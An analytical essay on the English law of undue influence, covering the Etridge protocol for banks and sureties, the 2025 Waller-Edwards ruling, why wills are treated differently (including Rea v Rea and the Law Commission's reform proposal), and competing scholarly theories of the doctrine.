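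The threshold for putting a bank on inquiry is deliberately much lower than the two-step test for presuming undue influence. A wife's ordinary guarantee of her husband's debts does not raise the presumption against him, but it always puts the bank on inquiry. This makes sense because a bank on inquiry faces only some letters and a solicitor's bill, whereas a presumption can decide a case.

In *Burch*, a junior employee who owned no shares in the company guaranteed its overdraft without limit and gave the bank a second charge over her flat. The Court of Appeal held that the bank was on inquiry. Lord Nicholls agreed that the principle could not sensibly be limited to sexual relationships.

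### The Etridge protocol

*O'Brien* required the bank to see the wife alone, tell her how much she might owe, warn her of the risk and urge her to take independent legal advice. Where the bank knew facts that made undue influence probable, it had to insist that she take it. Banks did not hold these meetings because they feared that a wife would later claim the manager had made promises to her. They preferred to ask a solicitor to confirm in writing that he had explained the documents. In 2001 the House of Lords accepted that practice but tightened it, creating what lawyers call the Etridge protocol.

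The bank must first write to the wife directly. It must tell her that it wants a solicitor to confirm that the transaction has been explained to her, and that the purpose is to stop her from disputing it later. She then chooses the solicitor, and the bank must wait for her answer. With the husband's consent, it must send her solicitor the relevant financial information, which usually includes the purpose of the loan, his current debts and the terms of the new borrowing. If he refuses consent, the transaction cannot go ahead. If the bank suspects that he has misled her or that she is not acting freely, it must tell her solicitor why. Finally, it must get the solicitor's written confirmation.

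The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and avoid technical language. Lord Nicholls set out a "core minimum" for the advice:

1. The solicitor explains the documents and their practical consequences, including that she could lose her home or go bankrupt.
2. He explains how serious the risks are. This covers the size and terms of the loan, the bank's power to change them without asking her, the amount of her own liability, and whether the couple have anything else to repay the debt with.
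3. He tells her clearly that she has a choice and that the decision is hers alone.
4. He checks whether she wants to go ahead, and whether she would like him to negotiate with the bank first, for example for a limit on her liability.

Lord Nicholls allowed the husband's solicitor to give this advice if the solicitor was satisfied that acting for the wife was in her interests and that he had no conflict. He recognised that she might be less open with a solicitor whose main client was her husband, and that the solicitor might give her interests less weight. But a separate solicitor would cost more, and some wives would prefer a family solicitor to a stranger. Cost seems a weak reason to accept an adviser with loyalties to the husband, because the wives most at risk would benefit least from that adviser's help.

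These steps are meant to make undue influence less likely, or less harmful, across the whole class of such transactions, not to find out whether a particular husband unduly influenced his wife. Lord Nicholls said so, and noted that "put on inquiry" is a misnomer because the bank does not have to inquire. He rejected a duty to investigate because it would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive. A solicitor would have to question every wife about her marriage to protect what Lord Nicholls presumed was a small minority. Many wives would be outraged, and the solicitor would usually lack the evidence to reach a reliable answer. A bank that follows the protocol can therefore keep its security even if a court later finds that the husband unduly influenced his wife, unless the bank knew or ought to have known that she had not received proper advice.

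The other judges endorsed the protocol but disagreed about what it achieved. According to Maher and Puttick, Lord Scott thought a bank could rely on the solicitor to have made sure the wife sufficiently understood the transaction. Lord Hobhouse objected that understanding does not protect a wife from undue influence, and that she had to have entered the transaction freely. He still adopted Lord Nicholls's steps because he believed they would secure her real consent. Nothing in the core minimum directly secures that consent, although a private meeting at which a professional says "you can refuse" may help a wavering wife.

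Australian courts have not adopted the protocol. In *Garcia v National Australia Bank* (1998), the High Court rejected the reasoning about constructive notice and kept a special rule for wives. Under that rule, a wife can escape a guarantee if she did not understand it and gains nothing from it, even if her husband did nothing wrong. She cannot escape if the bank explained the guarantee to her or knew that a competent and disinterested outsider had done so. The judges in *Thorne* said that their decision did not concern third parties. Maher and Puttick would not extend it to them, because a bank normally does not learn what a solicitor told his client and cannot know that she is ignoring his advice.

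### A bright line for joint loans

The protocol applies when one partner guarantees the other's debts, but not ordinarily when a couple borrow together for their joint purposes. In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), the UK Supreme Court decided how to treat loans that combine the two.

Ms Waller-Edwards began a relationship with Mr Bishop, a builder and developer, in 2011, when she was emotionally vulnerable. She owned a mortgage-free home valued at £600,000 and had about £150,000 in savings, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025). He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was building, which already had a charge on it. In 2013 the couple remortgaged that house for £384,000. The bank understood that the loan would pay off the existing mortgage and buy a property to let. It also required Mr Bishop to use £39,500 of the loan to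 pay off his own car and credit card debts. The relationship then ended, the couple fell into arrears, and in 2021 the bank went to court to take possession of the house, where she still lived.

The trial judge found that Mr Bishop had unduly influenced her, but held that the bank had not been put on inquiry. Two appeal courts agreed. The Court of Appeal asked, as a matter of "fact and degree", whether the loan as a whole was for the couple's joint purposes or for his. She lost because his debts accounted for only about a tenth of the loan.

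The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Lady Simler held that a lender is on inquiry whenever more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan visibly goes to pay off one borrower's debts. The other borrower is a surety for that part, because she takes on a liability and gets nothing for it. Adding a joint loan to a guarantee does not make the guarantee any safer. A lender also either follows the whole protocol or none of it, so grading the risk would serve no purpose. A lender can see from the application that one partner is taking on the other's debt, but usually cannot see who will really benefit from the money. The bank did not know, for instance, that Mr Bishop would use part of the loan to pay his former wife a divorce settlement.

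A bright-line rule will catch many harmless loans, such as one that a couple happily take out to consolidate their debts. *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, expects lenders to require independent advice more often and transactions to take longer. The court thought the extra burden modest because lenders already follow the same steps for guarantees. It wanted "workable simplicity", as quoted in the briefing, so that bank staff could apply the rule without exercising judgment. The court's choice seems right, given how little a lender can find out about a couple's relationship.

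A bank still does not have to follow the protocol when a husband presses his wife into a joint loan but the application shows only a shared purpose. Mrs Pitt lost for that reason in 1994. *Economic abuse, the bank, and the devil in the detail* (Rowan, 2025), written before the Supreme Court ruled, criticised the Court of Appeal for missing an opportunity to reconsider what banks should do for victims of economic abuse, a form of domestic abuse. The Supreme Court extended the protocol to more borrowers but did not change its requirements.

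### Does the advice protect anyone?

Counsel for the wives in *Etridge* told the House of Lords that legal advice under the old practice was often perfunctory, and that the banks knew it. They called independent advice "a fiction" and the system "a charade". Lord Nicholls described the quality of the advice as the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals, and suggested that solicitors had not understood what they were supposed to do. He set the core minimum to fix this. But he held that a bank may ordinarily assume that the solicitor did the job properly, so a wife who was badly advised must sue the solicitor rather than the bank.

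Mrs Etridge's own case shows how little that right can be worth. Auchmuty (2010), in *Judgment*, recounts that the solicitor the bank had nominated took her signature without explaining the charge on her home, then told the bank he had explained it. She lost her case against the bank because it was entitled to believe him. She also sued the solicitors. The Court of Appeal found them negligent but awarded her only nominal damages, because it thought she would have signed even with proper advice.

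Auchmuty's piece is a feminist rewriting of the *Etridge* decision, in the form of an additional judge's opinion. She welcomes Lord Nicholls's guidelines, but would have allowed Mrs Etridge's appeal. She mainly objects to the balance the other judges thought they were striking. Banks had ignored the private meeting called for in *O'Brien*, the courts had tolerated it, and the whole burden of protecting wives had passed to solicitors. She writes that lenders always threatened to restrict credit if judges asked more of them, but had never done so. She also doubts that lending on the family home is as valuable as the judges assumed, since most of the wives would rather have kept their homes than taken their husbands' risks. She thinks those who stand to gain most from a loan should bear some of its risk.

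Her point about credit matters because the case for limiting banks' duties rests largely on a prediction about how banks would react to stricter ones. But banks kept lending when their duties were light, and that is poor evidence of what they would do if a court could cancel their security whenever a husband had secretly bullied his wife.

Lord Millett, who as a judge had set the demanding standard in *Burch*, complained in 1998 that the courts had failed vulnerable people by replacing a proper investigation of the facts with a bright line. The line he criticised was the rule that the solicitor's confirmation protects the bank. Under that rule, a wife has no remedy against the bank if the solicitor advised her badly, or if she remained under her husband's influence despite good advice. The bright line in *Waller-Edwards* is a different rule, which brings more people within the protocol by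 simplifying the test for when it applies.

*Darling, please sign this form* (Lovric and Millbank, 2003) provides the best evidence on what advisers do. It surveyed guarantors and lawyers in New South Wales and reviewed litigated cases. Only 14% of the guarantors had received legal advice before signing, and only 20% said anyone had suggested it. Most of those who got advice found it inadequate and said it had no significant effect on their decision. The advice was often cursory and given shortly before they signed. The borrower had often arranged it, and sometimes the borrower or lender sat in. Almost half of the guarantors said the borrower was present when they signed.

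The solicitors' accounts were similar. Most saw their role as explaining the documents and the legal risks. A quarter thought they should make sure the guarantor understood the transaction, and a few thought they were protecting the guarantor's interests. None thought it was their job to make sure the guarantor was signing freely. Many lawyers said the advice really protected lenders, because it made the guarantee harder to challenge.

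Belinda Fehlberg's earlier English study of 22 guarantors, published in 1997, reached similar conclusions. According to Maher and Puttick's summary, the advice was usually a basic explanation of the main terms and often was not independent. Many wives who received good independent advice still signed for emotional reasons, including a wish to save their marriages.

Fehlberg's sample was small, and few of the Australian guarantors had received any advice to judge. Most of them had also been called on to pay, and people whose guarantees never caused trouble might remember the advice more favorably. Neither study tests the Etridge protocol, because Fehlberg's came before it and the Australian guarantors signed under different rules. The protocol forbids some of the practices they found, such as a husband sitting in on the advice, but it does not address the finding that well-advised wives often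 signed anyway.

The trial judge's findings in *UCB Corporate Services Ltd. v Williams* (2002), a case in the England and Wales Court of Appeal, suggest why. In 1991 a family garage business wanted to borrow £700,000, and the lender required charges over the partners' homes. Mrs Williams signed at a meeting with all the partners present. The solicitor warned her that she could lose her home if the business fell behind on repayments, but did not tell her how much it was borrowing or that the charge covered everything she and her husband might owe the lender. The judge found that her husband had unduly influenced her by keeping important facts from her. He also found that she would still have signed if she had been fully informed and free to decide, because she trusted her husband with money and her father-in-law was determined to go ahead.

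Her sister-in-law, Meinir Williams, also signed a charge over her home. She believed it secured a new debt of £700,000 and argued about it with her husband, at times heatedly. She signed against her better judgment, out of loyalty to him and because she did not want to be the one who wrecked the deal. She already knew she had a choice, so a solicitor who told her so would have told her nothing new.

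Maher and Puttick would therefore require more of the adviser in bank cases. The solicitor would read the husband's credit application and the bank's offer, then tell the wife whether she could sensibly enter into the transaction if she were free of his influence. The bank would need reasonable grounds to believe that she was free of it, and could rely on the solicitor's certificate as those grounds. In New South Wales and Victoria, the guarantor normally signs a declaration instead, which is weaker evidence because someone under another's influence may also sign the declaration.

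Advice on whether a transaction is wise gives a hesitant wife a reason to refuse, which a neutral explanation does not. It would also give more solicitors a chance to refuse a certificate, which would stop some of the worst loans. But Ms Thorne received this kind of advice twice and still signed. Maher and Puttick concede that the emotional pressure on some people may be so strong that nothing will prevent them from signing. Lord Nicholls thought the only way to ensure that no wife became a surety under undue influence was to ban such guarantees.

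## Why are wills treated differently from gifts?

English courts do not presume undue influence over a will. Anyone who challenges a will on this ground must prove that someone coerced the testator, the person who made it. Suppose an elderly woman gives her house to the daughter who looks after her. Under the *Etridge* test, the daughter may have to justify the gift. If the mother leaves her the house by will instead, the daughter's brothers must prove coercion to overturn the will for undue influence.

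### Persuasion and coercion

The test comes from *Hall v Hall* (1868), in which Sir J. P. Wilde, later Lord Penzance, told a jury that people seeking a legacy may appeal to a testator's affection, to gratitude for past services, or to pity for someone who would otherwise be destitute, and that they may press these appeals. Pressure becomes undue influence when it overpowers the testator's volition "without convincing the judgment". This can happen without force or threats, as when a testator gives in for the sake of peace and quiet. Lord Justice Newey quoted Wilde's words in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024).

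If a son tells his mother every Sunday for a year that he deserves the house, and she comes to agree, her will leaving it to him is therefore valid. If she still thinks his sister should have it and signs only to make him stop, the will is invalid. A neighbour who overheard every conversation might not be able to tell the two cases apart. Only the mother knows what she thought when she signed, and she cannot testify, because a will goes to probate only after its maker has died.

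In *Wingrove v Wingrove* (1885), Sir James Hannen told the jury that a coerced testator who could speak freely would say "this is not my wish, but I must do it". He added that very little pressure may coerce someone close to death, and that merely talking to them may tire them into agreeing.

Hannen's formula leaves out much of what equity treats as undue influence. Mrs Quek, who gave most of her assets to her pastor because she believed God had asked her to, would never have said the gift was not her wish. If she had left him the same property by will, an English court would probably have found no coercion.

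A separate rule, fraudulent calumny, covers someone who turns a testator against a relative with false accusations, but only if the accuser knows they are false or does not care whether they are true. *Influencing the future* (Learmonth, 2024), a conference paper by a barrister who works on contested wills, points out how much this allows. If a daughter wrongly tells her forgetful mother that her brother never visits, and the mother cuts him out as a result, the will stands as long as the daughter believed what she said.

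### Why there is no presumption

One reason judges give for treating wills differently is testamentary freedom, the right to leave property to whomever one likes. The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reforms in England and Wales, wrote in its 2025 report *Modernising Wills Law* that this right reflects the idea that people are the best judges of what they owe their own families and friends. The law allows people to be capricious or spiteful in their wills. If unusual legacies called for an explanation, judges would soon be deciding which legacies were reasonable.

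Another reason is that wills normally benefit those close to the testator, as when a widow leaves her house to her children. The people with the most influence over a testator are often those she most wants to benefit, so a close relationship and a large legacy are weak evidence of abuse. In *Parfitt v Lawless* (1872), Lord Penzance said that a parent, a husband or even a lawyer could lawfully use their natural influence to obtain a legacy, as long as the testator understood the will and remained a free agent. The legacy in that case went to a Catholic priest who had lived in the testator's household as chaplain. The court refused to presume undue influence, although a lifetime gift to him would have raised the same suspicions as Miss Allcard's gifts to her sisterhood.

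Penzance also pointed out that someone who receives a gift takes part in the transaction and can be asked to explain it, whereas a legatee may not know that the will exists. Finally, a will takes nothing from the testator while she is alive, and she can revoke it. But the power to revoke gives little protection to a testator who lives with the person influencing her until she dies.

These are good reasons not to presume undue influence from a close relationship and a large legacy alone. They are much weaker when the main beneficiary helped arrange the will, because that person does know how it was made.

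### Rea v Rea

Anna Rea died in July 2016, aged 85. In 1986 she had made a will dividing her estate equally among her daughter Rita and her three sons. Rita moved in to care for her after Anna had a heart attack in 2009. Two of the sons also helped for a time in 2015 but stopped that November. Within days, Rita booked an appointment with a solicitor, Savita Sukul, who had no previous connection with her. On 7 December Anna signed a new will that left Rita the house in south London, her only substantial asset, and divided the rest among all four children.

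Mrs Sukul was alert to the risk of undue influence and asked to see Anna alone, but Anna insisted that Rita stay. Anna said that her sons had abandoned her, and she rejected Rita's suggestions of legacies for the grandchildren and for Paula Batson, a friend of Rita's who lived with them. Mrs Sukul then asked Anna's family doctor to assess her mental capacity. He asked Anna whether anyone was putting pressure on her, and she said no. At a second meeting, without Rita, Anna changed the draft to give her sons a share of whatever was left after the gift of the house.

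The sons contested the will and lost the first trial in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ordered another because the judge had wrongly restricted the questioning of Rita. At the second trial, in 2023, Judge Hodge found that Anna had the capacity to make the will and knew what was in it. There was no direct evidence of coercion, but he inferred it from eight factors that he thought pointed to it "inexorably". The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in February 2024, with Lord Justice Newey going through the factors one by one.

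| Judge Hodge's factor | Newey's answer |
|---|---|
| Anna was frail and vulnerable, and Rita was forceful | Anna could think for herself, and forceful people do not routinely coerce others |
| Anna depended on Rita | Six years of care gave Anna a good reason to favour her |
| Rita gave untrue evidence about how the will came about | She may have been hiding persuasion |
| Anna made the will days after two sons stopped helping | Their withdrawal gave her a motive of her own |
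| Rita booked the solicitor, and Anna wanted her at the first meeting | Elderly people often ask their children to make appointments, and Rita missed the second meeting |
| The will broke with one that had stood for nearly 30 years, and one clause sounded like Rita | An old will may need changing, and nobody had asked Rita about the clause in court |
| Rita wanted to secure a home, and Anna may not have known that Rita owned a flat | Rita's motive fitted persuasion equally well, and Anna's mistake made a free gift more likely |
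| Neither woman told the sons about the will | They may have been embarrassed or afraid of a row |

Newey also thought Judge Hodge had given too little weight to three witnesses he had accepted as reliable. The solicitor and the doctor had seen no sign of coercion, and Ms Batson described Anna as strong-minded and "not a push-over". In July 2024, the Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal.

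Nineteenth-century judges had said that undue influence was proved only if the facts were inconsistent with any innocent explanation. Newey relaxed this test, holding that coercion need only be more probable than any other explanation. But he added that it will commonly be appropriate to treat undue influence as "inherently improbable", because beneficiaries are more likely to rely on affection, gratitude or persuasion than on coercion.

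He saw three possibilities in Anna's case: she thought of the new will herself, Rita persuaded her, or Rita coerced her. He considered coercion no more likely than persuasion. So the probability of coercion could not exceed 50%, and any chance that the will was Anna's own idea made it lower.

Weak factors can still add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight was 1.3 times as likely if Rita coerced Anna as if she did not. If the factors were independent, together they would multiply the odds of coercion by about eight. A judge who started with odds of 1:9 would end up just below 50%, and one who started at 1:4 would reach about 67%. In practice the combined effect would be smaller because the factors overlap. A frail person, for example, is usually dependent too. Still, the result can depend heavily on the starting odds, and Newey gave no figures for them. He did accept that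 they vary with the facts, quoting Baroness Hale's remark that an animal seen in Regent's Park is probably a dog, unless it is standing next to the lions' enclosure at the zoo and the door is open.

Learmonth thinks that six of the eight factors are common when people make wills, and suspects that Judge Hodge "smelt" something about Rita that he could not put into words. He is more critical of the assumption that undue influence is improbable. A frail person may give in because weeks of repetition have worn her down, and the relative who does this may sincerely believe he is only persuading her. Such coercion need not be rare, and a person can allege it without alleging anything like fraud. Learmonth concedes that Anna may not have been so easily worn down.

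The result in *Rea* seems right, mainly because Anna revised the will when Rita was out of the room. Anna's denial to the doctor is weaker evidence, since a coerced woman might have said the same. But Newey's general assumption fits a healthy testator with several attentive relatives much better than it fits one who is ill, isolated and dependent on one person.

Challengers sometimes win on circumstantial evidence. In *Jones v Jones* (2023), a daughter isolated her mother and reacted angrily when an uncle advised the mother to divide her estate equally. According to The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence*, no lawyer or doctor was involved when the mother signed the will, and the daughter continued to distance her from family, friends, social workers and the police. The judge found that the daughter had overcome her mother's volition, so the will failed.

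### The Law Commission's proposal

Challengers face other obstacles besides proof. Learmonth notes that some barristers regard an allegation of coercion as close to one of fraud, which their professional rules forbid them to make without some solid evidence. A challenger who fails will rarely recover legal costs from the estate, even if the suspicion was reasonable. Some challengers who suspect undue influence therefore argue instead that the testator did not know and approve what was in the will.

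The Law Commission concluded in May 2025 that undue influence over wills is too hard to prove, and that the law does not adequately protect vulnerable testators from financial abuse. The draft Bill in the Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) would change how courts decide these cases:

1. A party to a dispute over a will alleges that a particular person exerted undue influence over the testator.
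2. The court asks whether the evidence provides reasonable grounds to suspect this. It must consider any evidence about that person's conduct in relation to the will, any relationship of influence between them and the testator, and the circumstances in which the will was made. It may also consider anything else it thinks relevant.
3. If there are reasonable grounds, the court may infer undue influence, but it does not have to.
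4. The court cannot draw the inference if someone proves, on the balance of probabilities, that there was no undue influence.

The Bill keeps the definition from *Hall*, so insistent persuasion would remain lawful, and a challenger could still prove coercion in the ordinary way. The new power would cover existing wills, as long as the people who made them die after it comes into force.

The Commission says that an "evidential burden", which is only a need to produce evidence, would shift to the person seeking to prove the will. English judges already use such a burden when they decide whether a testator had mental capacity. In *Key v Key*, as quoted in a later judgment published by The National Archives, Justice Briggs explained that a court presumes capacity if a will is properly signed and looks rational. The challenger must then raise a real doubt, and if they succeed, the person defending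 the will must establish capacity. The draft Bill also goes beyond an evidential burden. Its phrase "unless the contrary is proved on the balance of probabilities" describes a burden of persuasion, softened by the court's freedom not to draw the inference.

Learmonth criticised the 2017 version of the proposal, which adapted the *Etridge* test to wills. He predicted years of litigation over vague terms, and thought judges would end up deciding whether a will was fair. He also asked whether "undue influence" would still mean coercion. The 2025 version settles that question, and it does not require the challenger to show that the terms of the will call for explanation. But it is still vague, because nobody yet knows how much evidence will count as reasonable grounds to suspect coercion. A low threshold would encourage claims from disappointed relatives. One senior judge observed that they can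 often persuade themselves that a will did not express what the testator wanted.

Learmonth also doubts that burdens of proof matter much, because judges who have heard all the evidence usually decide which side is more likely to be right. If a judge thinks there is a 40% chance of coercion, the will survives whichever side has the burden of persuasion. The burden decides the case only when the judge cannot say which side is more likely to be right. That may happen more often with wills than in other cases, since the testator is dead and the beneficiary may be the only witness.

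The proposal could also achieve less than the Commission hopes if judges keep Newey's assumption that coercion is improbable, because they may then need very little evidence to conclude that none occurred. In *Rea*, the eight factors would probably have given reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the evidence of the solicitor, the doctor and Ms Batson might well have been enough for the court to uphold the will.

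The government has not yet said whether it accepts the proposal. The *Government response to the Law Commission report Making a Will* (2025), published the same day as the report, welcomed it and promised to consider it in detail. According to Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026), the justice minister Sarah Sackman told the House of Commons on 30 June 2026 that the government would "respond in due course". In October a House of Lords committee wrote to complain of inaction. *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (Rose, 2026) reported on 25 November that Sackman had replied that work was "actively progressing" and that the ministry aimed to publish its response as soon as possible. Her strongest hints were about electronic wills. She mentioned safeguards for vulnerable testators but made no commitment on undue influence.

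### British Columbia, the United States and Florida

Other places, such as British Columbia, already shift the burden of proof. Under section 52 of the province's Wills, Estates and Succession Act, if a challenger shows that the testator depended on the alleged influencer, or that the relationship had the potential for domination, the person defending the will must disprove undue influence. *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence* (2025), an article by the Canadian law firm Hull & Hull, describes this rule using *Kerfoot v Richter* (2018), in which a judge remarked that "proving undue influence is not easy".

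Section 52 can apply even when nothing about the will itself is suspicious. It therefore covers abuse that leaves no trace, but also almost anyone who nurses a dependent parent and inherits from them. Anna's sons could have triggered it just by showing how much she relied on Rita.

American courts usually presume undue influence in a will only if the challenger shows both a confidential relationship, in which the testator relied on the alleged influencer or was under their control, and suspicious circumstances. These might include the testator's weakness, the beneficiary's part in preparing the will, secrecy, or an abrupt change from earlier wills. In most states the presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence, so the challenger still has to persuade the court.

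Florida used to follow this approach. In *In re Estate of Carpenter* (1971), its Supreme Court held that the presumption arises when a substantial beneficiary has a confidential relationship with the testator and is active in procuring the will. Signs of active procurement include recommending the lawyer, being present when the testator asks for a will, and knowing its contents before the testator signs. The beneficiary could rebut the presumption by reasonably explaining their part in the will. In 2002 the legislature amended section 733.107 of the Florida Statutes so that the presumption shifts the burden of proof itself. It cited a public policy against the abuse of confidential relationships, much like Chief Justice Latham's reason in *Johnson v Buttress*.

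Suppose a daughter arranged her mother's will and testifies that the will was her mother's idea. The judge finds her story plausible but cannot decide whether to believe it. The challenger loses under the usual American rule, which requires the daughter only to produce evidence, but wins in Florida, where the daughter must persuade the judge.

| | What triggers the rule | What shifts | Who must answer |
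|---|---|---|---|
| Current English law | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody, until the challenger has evidence of coercion |
| Law Commission proposal | Reasonable grounds to suspect undue influence | Burden of persuasion, though the court may decline to infer undue influence | Whoever defends the will |
| British Columbia | Dependence or potential for domination | Burden of persuasion | Whoever defends the will |
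| Usual American rule | Confidential relationship and suspicious circumstances | Evidential burden | Whoever defends the will |
| Florida | Confidential relationship, substantial benefit and active procurement | Burden of persuasion | Whoever defends the will, usually the beneficiary who procured it |

The Law Commission justifies its proposal by saying that the alleged influencer is the person best able to explain how the will came about. That was true of Rita, who was defending the will herself. But if Anna had left the house to a charity at Rita's urging, the charity might have had to prove that nobody had coerced Anna, although it knew nothing about what had happened there. Florida largely avoids this problem, because its presumption applies to a beneficiary who took an active part in procuring the will. An honest beneficiary may still struggle to rebut it. A daughter who was her mother's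 only carer may have no other witness to their conversations, and the judge may think she has the most to gain from lying.

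## Does the stronger party have to do anything wrong?

To overturn a will for undue influence, a challenger must show that someone coerced the testator. But English judges have taken back lifetime gifts from recipients they were willing to treat as blameless. Scholars disagree about whether the justification is a defect in the giver's consent, the recipient's conduct, or the relationship between the two.

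### Gifts set aside without blame

The trial judge was largely sympathetic to Susan Osborn, whose neighbour Dennis Pritler had given her almost £300,000. He found her essentially truthful, and accepted that Mr Pritler knew she was unhappily married and wanted to help her set up on her own. In the Court of Appeal, in *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), her barrister argued that a recipient rebuts the presumption of undue influence by showing that their conduct was unimpeachable, or at least not sinister.

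Sir Martin Nourse said that Mrs Osborn could not keep the gift merely because her conduct was unimpeachable, even if it was. The court intervenes on grounds of public policy, which requires positive proof that the recipient did not betray or abuse the giver's trust. He did not think her conduct was unimpeachable. At Mr Pritler's wake, a cousin's husband said the family would want to provide for her if Mr Pritler had not, and she said nothing about the gift. She later told the estate's solicitor twice that she had no relevant papers. The trial judge accepted that her husband had ordered her to keep quiet and that she was afraid of him. Lord Justice Ward was prepared to accept that she had done nothing reprehensible, but he still agreed that she had to return the money.

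*Pesticcio v Huet* (2004) is a clearer example, because nobody had accused the recipient of anything. Bernard Pesticcio had mental and physical disabilities and lived in a nursing home. In February 1998 he gave his sister, Maureen Niersmans, a house he had inherited from his mother, and in December 1999 she sold it for £50,000, according to Neuberger's trial judgment (2003). One of his brothers sued on his behalf. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports that a solicitor had met Mr Pesticcio several times at his sister's request. But the solicitor had not explained Mr Pesticcio's options or pointed out the disadvantage of giving the house away without placing any legal obligation on his sister.

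Mrs Niersmans appealed, stressing that no one had alleged wrongdoing. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal, holding that the basis for intervening is "not the commission of a dishonest or wrongful act by the defendant", as quoted in *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, a case summary. A court can set a gift aside even if the recipient's behaviour is beyond criticism.

This is hard to reconcile with *Etridge*. Lord Nicholls described both actual and presumed undue influence as forms of "unacceptable conduct", and said that in presumed cases the stronger party takes "unfair advantage" of their influence. If the presumption is only evidence that the stronger party preferred their own interests, a judge who has heard all the evidence and concludes that the stronger party did nothing wrong should reject the claim.

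Four days after the judgment in *Hammond*, Mitchell's message to an online discussion group, *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), contrasted the decision with the House of Lords' "frequent loose references" to wrongfulness. A journal note, *Taking the “Undue” Out of Presumed Undue Influence?*, criticised the House of Lords for favouring a theory based on conduct without addressing a long line of cases based on consent. The Court of Appeal has not been consistent since. Sheehan's *Defendant-Sided Unjust Factors* (2016) contrasts *Hammond* with *RBS v Chandra* (2011), in which Lord Justice Patten thought the usual language of abuse, exploitation and domination described "some conscious act of wrong-doing".

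*Hammond* and *Etridge* are compatible if Mrs Osborn abused Mr Pritler's trust without meaning him harm. She said she was "flabbergasted" when her son added up the investments, but she never told Mr Pritler the total. Her son, the former bank manager, said he had not thought it his job to suggest advice because he was acting for his mother. If accepting a fortune from a dependent man in this way counts as preferring one's own interests, the two decisions agree. But then abuse does not require bad intent, and judges need another way to explain what makes influence undue.

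### Impaired consent

In *On the Nature of Undue Influence* (1997), Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argue that undue influence rests on the weaker party's "excessive dependence" rather than "wicked exploitation" by the stronger party. They would treat all cases of improper pressure, such as the threat of prosecution in *Williams v Bayley*, as duress. In the remaining cases, in their view, a court undoes the transaction solely because the relationship has deprived the weaker party of their autonomy and markedly impaired their capacity for independent judgment.

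On this theory the stronger party's motives are irrelevant. In the same way, when someone pays a bill twice by mistake, even an honest creditor has to return the second payment. Mrs Niersmans lost her gift although she was innocent, and Miss Skinner's innocence was no defence to Miss Allcard's claim. Some Australian judges have said similar things. Wiki Law School's *Contracts/Undue influence* quotes Justice Deane of the High Court of Australia as saying that undue influence "looks to the quality of the consent" of the weaker party.

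*Hammond* is an imperfect fit because Nourse relied mainly on Mr Pritler's ignorance, and someone can be unaware of a tax bill and still make decisions independently.

*Thorne v Kennedy*, the case of the prenuptial agreements, raises a different problem for Birks and Chin's theory. The judges who found undue influence concentrated on Ms Thorne's lack of free choice, as Birks and Chin would. But she lacked that choice largely because of Mr Kennedy's ultimatum, and Birks and Chin classify pressure cases as duress, which requires an illegitimate threat. Mr Kennedy was entitled to refuse to marry her. Courts sometimes treat a lawful threat as duress when the demand that goes with it is improper, as in blackmail, but a demand for a prenuptial agreement does not obviously qualify. A defender of the theory could argue that Ms Thorne's dependence was enough without the ultimatum, since the trial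 judge found that she relied on Mr Kennedy for everything.

The theory conflicts most with *Etridge* and *Chandra*. A defender could say that most people who exploit a relationship also impair the other person's judgment, so judges who condemn the exploiter are describing what usually happens rather than stating a legal requirement. Sheehan agrees that undue influence does not require wrongdoing, but thinks Birks and Chin offer a false choice because the courts care about both the weaker party's consent and how the stronger party came to affect it.

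### Disloyalty

Rick Bigwood (2011) looks to the stronger party instead. In *Ill-Gotten Contracts in New Zealand*, he treats presumed undue influence as a branch of fiduciary law, which restrains people who are supposed to serve someone else's interests from serving their own. He distinguishes a vulnerable person who would look after her own interests if she could, such as a sick or inexperienced seller dealing with a shrewd stranger, from one who lets another person make her decisions. The second has stopped trying to look after her own interests, which leaves her open to betrayal. Bigwood thinks the person she trusts owes her more than a stranger would.

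Bigwood thinks the presumption exists because betrayal is difficult to prove. The stronger party's influence gives them an opportunity to abuse it, the gift gives them a motive, and outsiders cannot find out what happened. In these circumstances, a court presumes that the stronger party abused their influence. Bigwood accepts that some innocent people will lose their gifts, and calls this "a risk worth running". He can therefore explain *Hammond* and *Pesticcio* without supposing that either recipient was dishonest.

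Bigwood cannot explain *Etridge* and doesn't try to. He says the House of Lords ignored the older cases and substituted "assertion" for analysis. He also objects that Lord Nicholls extended undue influence to people who are vulnerable but have not placed their trust in anyone. Bigwood would protect them through the doctrine of unconscionable dealing, which he thinks is now almost impossible to tell apart from undue influence in England. He may be right about the history, but his theory is better read as a proposal for English law than as a description of it.

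Nelson Enonchong, whose textbook Sheehan discusses, objects that relationships of influence differ from fiduciary relationships. Mrs Osborn, for example, had authority to draw on Mr Pritler's bank account, which she used mostly for his bills and food, but it seems strange to say that by cooking for a neighbour she had promised to serve only his interests. Sheehan replies that the two do differ, but that the law protects both for the same reason, to let people trust others safely.

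Bigwood's idea of "transactional neglect", from his work on unconscionable dealing, fits Mrs Osborn better. He uses "exploitation" only for deliberate or reckless conduct, and points out that courts also grant relief against people who merely ought to have known of the other's weakness. Their fault is that they had reason to suspect the other person was at a serious disadvantage and did not take reasonable precautions. Bigwood does not offer this as a theory of undue influence, but Ward's main complaint about Mrs Osborn and her son was very similar. Ward thought the son had no legal duty to Mr Pritler, but that it would have been prudent for him to tell his mother that Mr Pritler needed advice.

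### The norms of a relationship

Mindy Chen-Wishart's 2006 chapter *Undue Influence: Beyond Impaired Consent and Wrong-Doing* sets out a third theory, which Sheehan largely accepts. She thinks any account that considers only one party must fail. The weaker party lowers her guard because she trusts the other to look after her. Influence becomes undue when the stronger party uses the relationship improperly, to get something they should not have. Courts protect a kind of dependence that people need and often benefit from by holding the stronger party to the norms of the relationship. In *Undue Influence and Exploitation* (2019), Saprai starts from a similar idea, contrasting the "thick" trust of close relationships with the "thin" trust between people who make ordinary contracts.

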